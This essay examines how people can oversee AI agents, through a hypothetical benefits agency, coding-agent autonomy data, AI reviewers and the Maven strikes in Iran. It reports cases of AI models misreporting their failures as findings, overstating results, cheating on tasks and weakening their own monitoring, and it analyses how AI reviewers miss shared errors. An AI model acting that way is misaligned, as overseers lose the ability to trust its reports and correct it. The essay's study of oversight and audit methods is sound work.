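Suppose the benefits agency gives its investigators' work to an AI agent. When the care worker's claim comes up, the agent reads her form, fetches the wage records, sees that one month's pay is twice that of the others and emails her employer. Five days later the employer hasn't replied, so the agent calculates an overpayment from the records it has and drafts a letter asking for the money. A supervisor asked to approve the email would have done so, and the arithmetic is correct. But between sending the email and calculating the overpayment, the agent mistakenly treated the employer's silence as confirmation.

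If the agent takes 40 steps on each of 200,000 claims a year, it takes 8 million steps in total. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 67,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 41 people, who would still have to notice what the agent had assumed.

Agents also remove a limit that has protected claimants by accident. The agency investigates 10,000 people a year because its staff can't open more files, while an agent could open all 200,000 at almost no cost. In the earlier formula for when an investigation is worthwhile, cutting the cost from €500 to nothing lowers the threshold from a 73% chance of an overpayment to 27%, but the average claim has only a 5% chance. If investigations stayed as burdensome for claimants as they are now, opening every file would do €57 million of harm to honest people and recover at most €8 million. With agents, only the written threshold can prevent this.

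An agent also has to interpret its instructions, and may do so in a way nobody intended. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on those models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported the failures as a key finding about the models. Someone approving each command could have caught the mistake only by knowing in advance how much text the models needed, whereas anyone who looked at the results could have asked why a fifth of them were blank.

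### How people supervise coding agents

The most detailed evidence on how people handle this comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The paper analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent. It could see only single actions in products that other companies had built on Claude, and it sampled 998,481 of these actions. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the records themselves, so they had Claude classify them.

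Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets every action through automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

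Anthropic interprets the two rows together as a change in how users oversee the agent. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the news site The Decoder played down the difference, writing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate is also measured per turn, so experienced users interrupt less often per action if their turns contain more than 1.8 times as many actions as beginners' turns.

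Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026. People also take part less as the work gets harder. In the sample of single actions, a human had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

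The agent makes up part of the difference by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent is unsure, but it wouldn't have helped the care worker, whose agent had no doubts about the employer's silence.

Anthropic concludes that lawmakers shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, and its study measured what users did but not whether they prevented harm. Its conclusion still seems right, because people can't usefully check every action any more than they can read 8 million steps. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a 93% approval rate for agents' requests, which could mean that most requests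 were fine or that people had stopped reading them.

But nearly half of the actions in the sample were in software engineering, where a programmer can test the output by running the code. A benefits agency has no such test for whether the debt claimed in a letter is real. Anthropic expects the shift away from approving actions to be slower where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it. Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared irreversible, such as sending a customer an email, but that is about 8,000 actions, and approving actions like these beforehand may be worth the delay.

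### Goals, permissions and samples

If people can't approve the steps, they have to decide beforehand what the agent may do. Darapaneni and colleagues divide an agent's authority into four sets of rights and point out that ordinary access control covers only the first.

| Right | What it settles | For the benefits agency's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which records it may read | Claims, payments and wages, but no health records |
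| Inference | What it may conclude from them | That two months' wages may be in one entry, but never that silence means agreement |
| Tools | Which software it may use | The form for contacting employers, but not the payment system |
| Action | What it may change | It may ask for payslips, but a person must approve any demand for money |

The second row is the easiest to forget. Human investigators know that an employer who ignores an email hasn't confirmed anything, so nobody wrote it down. Before launch, the agency could run the agent on a few hundred old claims whose correct answers are already known, and read how the agent reached its own. The agency would then add an entry to that row for each odd reading of the instructions.

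After launch, staff should read a random sample of claims from beginning to end, which would tell them much more than a random sample of single steps. Darapaneni and colleagues want a record that runs from the source data to the effect on the person, with an entry wherever one agent passes work to another. Errors are likely at these handoffs. For example, one agent may note "employer contacted, no objection", and the next may write a letter that treats the wages as confirmed.

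If auditors read 300 complete histories and find no serious fault, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as 1%. Across 200,000 claims, that would mean serious faults in the claims of 2,000 people. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the sample size.

The agency also has to check the results against something other than the agent's own summary. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to discover a new training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the gain reported in that paper, and according to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise".

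*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks. But the number of incidents can still rise if agents are given more work. If an agency halves its agents' rate of misconduct and gives them three times as much work, it will have 50% more incidents.

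### AI as the reviewer

Another AI could read all 8 million steps and spot patterns across files, such as the 900 wrong flags from one payroll program. An investigator's free-text note that an employer had "done the wages oddly again" would no longer be lost when the case was recorded as "no overpayment".

Software companies already use AI reviewers to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's attention. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, lets most commands through because they are on a safe list or run in a sealed-off environment. An AI classifier judges the rest and blocks about 4% of them. The agent receives an explanation for each block so it can try something safer, and only about 7% of conversations in this mode interrupt the user. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also lists automatic review among the protections its users normally get.

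Cursor's figures show that the reviewer rarely interrupts users, which they will like, but not how many of its blocks were correct or how many harmful actions it allowed. When a blocked agent finds another way to do the job, someone should be able to see what it tried first.

A bigger worry is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both run on the same model. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 200 of 10,000 claims, and the reviewer catches 90% of errors in tests. If it did equally well on real claims, it would miss 20 errors. But if half of the 200 errors come from treating an employer's silence as agreement, and the reviewer does the same, it would miss all 100 of those and 10 of the others, or 110 in total. It would still score 90% in tests if nobody had thought to include a claim where the employer didn't reply.

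An AI reviewer might also favour work by AI over better work by people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI repeated its tests with newer models in November, and none met its standard for employees on any task. A reviewer that favoured AI could hide such a shortfall. It might tell the benefits agency that its AI agents write better case reports than its investigators do, and the agency might dismiss the investigators on that evidence.

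The agent must also be unable to change the reviewer's settings or the logs the reviewer reads. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, according to ABC News. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

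### Auditing the reviewer against human judgement

An agency can find out how good its AI reviewer is by having people judge some of the same cases. If the reviewer read 10,000 claims that the agent handled and objected to 400, the sample has to include some of the 9,600 it passed, because any errors it missed are among those.

| | Claims | Claims that experts judge | Faulty, according to the experts | Estimated faulty claims in all |
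|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objected | 400 | 200 | 150 | 300 |
| Reviewer passed | 9,600 | 600 | 12 | 192 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 162 | 492 |

The reviewer caught about 300 of 492 faulty claims, or 61%. This estimate is based on only 12 misses, and the 95% range for the catch rate is about 50% to 78%.

A vendor could truthfully say the same reviewer agrees with experts 97% of the time, because nearly all the claims are fine and the reviewer passes nearly all of them. A program that passed every claim without reading it would agree with the experts 95% of the time. An agency should therefore ask what share of faults the reviewer catches and what share of its objections are right, and ignore the agreement rate.

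The experts must reach their verdicts before they see the reviewer's, or automation bias will make the reviewer look better than it is. They also need evidence from outside the file. If they read only the agent's log, they may accept "no objection from employer" too, so they should phone the employer for some claims. Two experts should judge each claim separately. If they disagree on one claim in ten, the agency's criteria are unclear, and it should clarify them before blaming the software.

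The agency needs a separate test of whether the AI reviewer prefers work done by AI. It could take 100 pairs of case reports, one by an investigator and one by an agent, in which experts preferred the investigator's. It would remove the names and show each pair in both orders, in case the reviewer tends to pick whichever report comes first. If the reviewer chooses the agent's report in 60 of the pairs, it shouldn't be grading agents against people. Running each case several times also helps. Cursor did this to find verdicts that changed between runs and made its classifier more consistent, though a consistent classifier can still be wrong.

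An AI reviewer from a different company may share fewer of the agent's mistakes, but models trained on similar text can go wrong in similar ways. The agency can measure the overlap by giving both reviewers the errors its experts found and counting how many both miss. It should repeat the audit whenever it changes the agent, the reviewer or their instructions. It also needs to keep enough staff who investigate claims without AI, or in a few years it will have nobody whose judgement can serve as the standard.

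Some work remains for people however well the AI reviewer performs. The reviewer can check whether the agent followed the agency's criteria, but the care worker's five weeks of worry don't appear in any log, so someone has to ask her about them. A reviewer that works from the written objective also can't discover that the objective is wrong.

### A thousand targets in a day

War severely tests whether human approval can keep up with software. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

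Each target may have got more than 86 seconds of thought. If 20 officers had shared the approvals around the clock, each could have spent 29 minutes on a target, and staff may have prepared many targets in advance. So the pace alone doesn't prove that any particular approval was careless.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The causes are disputed. Newsweek describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision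 and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

Even if a human did approve the Minab strike, we can learn little from that about how the campaign chose its targets. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer who checked the target against the same records would have found a match, even after an hour of checking. Before the first strike, someone responsible for the whole list could have asked how many of the 1,000 targets had no recent evidence behind them, which one search would have shown if the records held dates.

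The pace matters more for stopping the strikes. Suppose the first report of a terrible mistake takes six hours to reach someone who can pause them. At one strike every 86 seconds, about 250 more will have happened by then. A commander who wants a warning to arrive within ten strikes has to get it through in about 14 minutes or slow the campaign down. The people who set the aims of the war have to judge whether 1,000 strikes a day serve those aims, and with how much harm to civilians, because approving individual strikes can't settle that question.

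### Who may set the objective

In November 2026 leaders of the big AI companies argued in public about whether people should keep making the largest decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any person. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Amodei, who said in February of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

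Rivals spoke against the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei answered on the day the article appeared. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but he thinks giving it more independence in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug is often desirable and will save many lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused the rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building their products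 any differently. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they want people to stay in charge of society. But the line between governing and doing a task is less clear than Amodei's examples suggest. A passenger tells a self-driving car where to go, and nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, so statistics can show when the car should drive. The benefits agency's agent also has a task, but if it is told to "reduce overpayments fairly", it has to decide how much harm to honest claimants is acceptable for each euro recovered. The agency would then have let the agent set the objective, without anyone voting for that.

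There is good evidence for letting AI choose its methods when people have set the measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, out of language models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from didn't help. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of work comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested on public benchmarks instead of being judged by a fallible human. They cite an argument that an automated researcher's errors could go unnoticed in tasks that are hard to supervise.

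People often choose objectives badly, which is the main argument for letting AI choose them as well. An operations manager sets a threshold based on the number of staff, and a town adopts one housing rule without knowing there was another. An AI would probably be no more careless. But its choice of objectives can't be tested the way a car can, because any test needs a measure of success, and people disagree about that measure. No amount of data on homelessness can settle how much extra weight Ana deserves. If an AI also wrote the measure by which people later judged it, they would lose the outside check that every remedy in this field depends on.

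*We need to draw a line in the sand* (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which the UK government hopes countries will agree to during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact has four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and they should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and is kept out of the hands of bad actors. The first guardrail does not specify whose wishes AI should follow, and G20 governments will disagree about that.

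An organisation can use AI to help draft its objectives and still choose between them itself. The benefits agency could ask an AI to draft five versions of its objective and list who would lose under each. It should ask the AI not to rank the versions, because committee members may accept a recommended option as readily as a clerk accepts a score.
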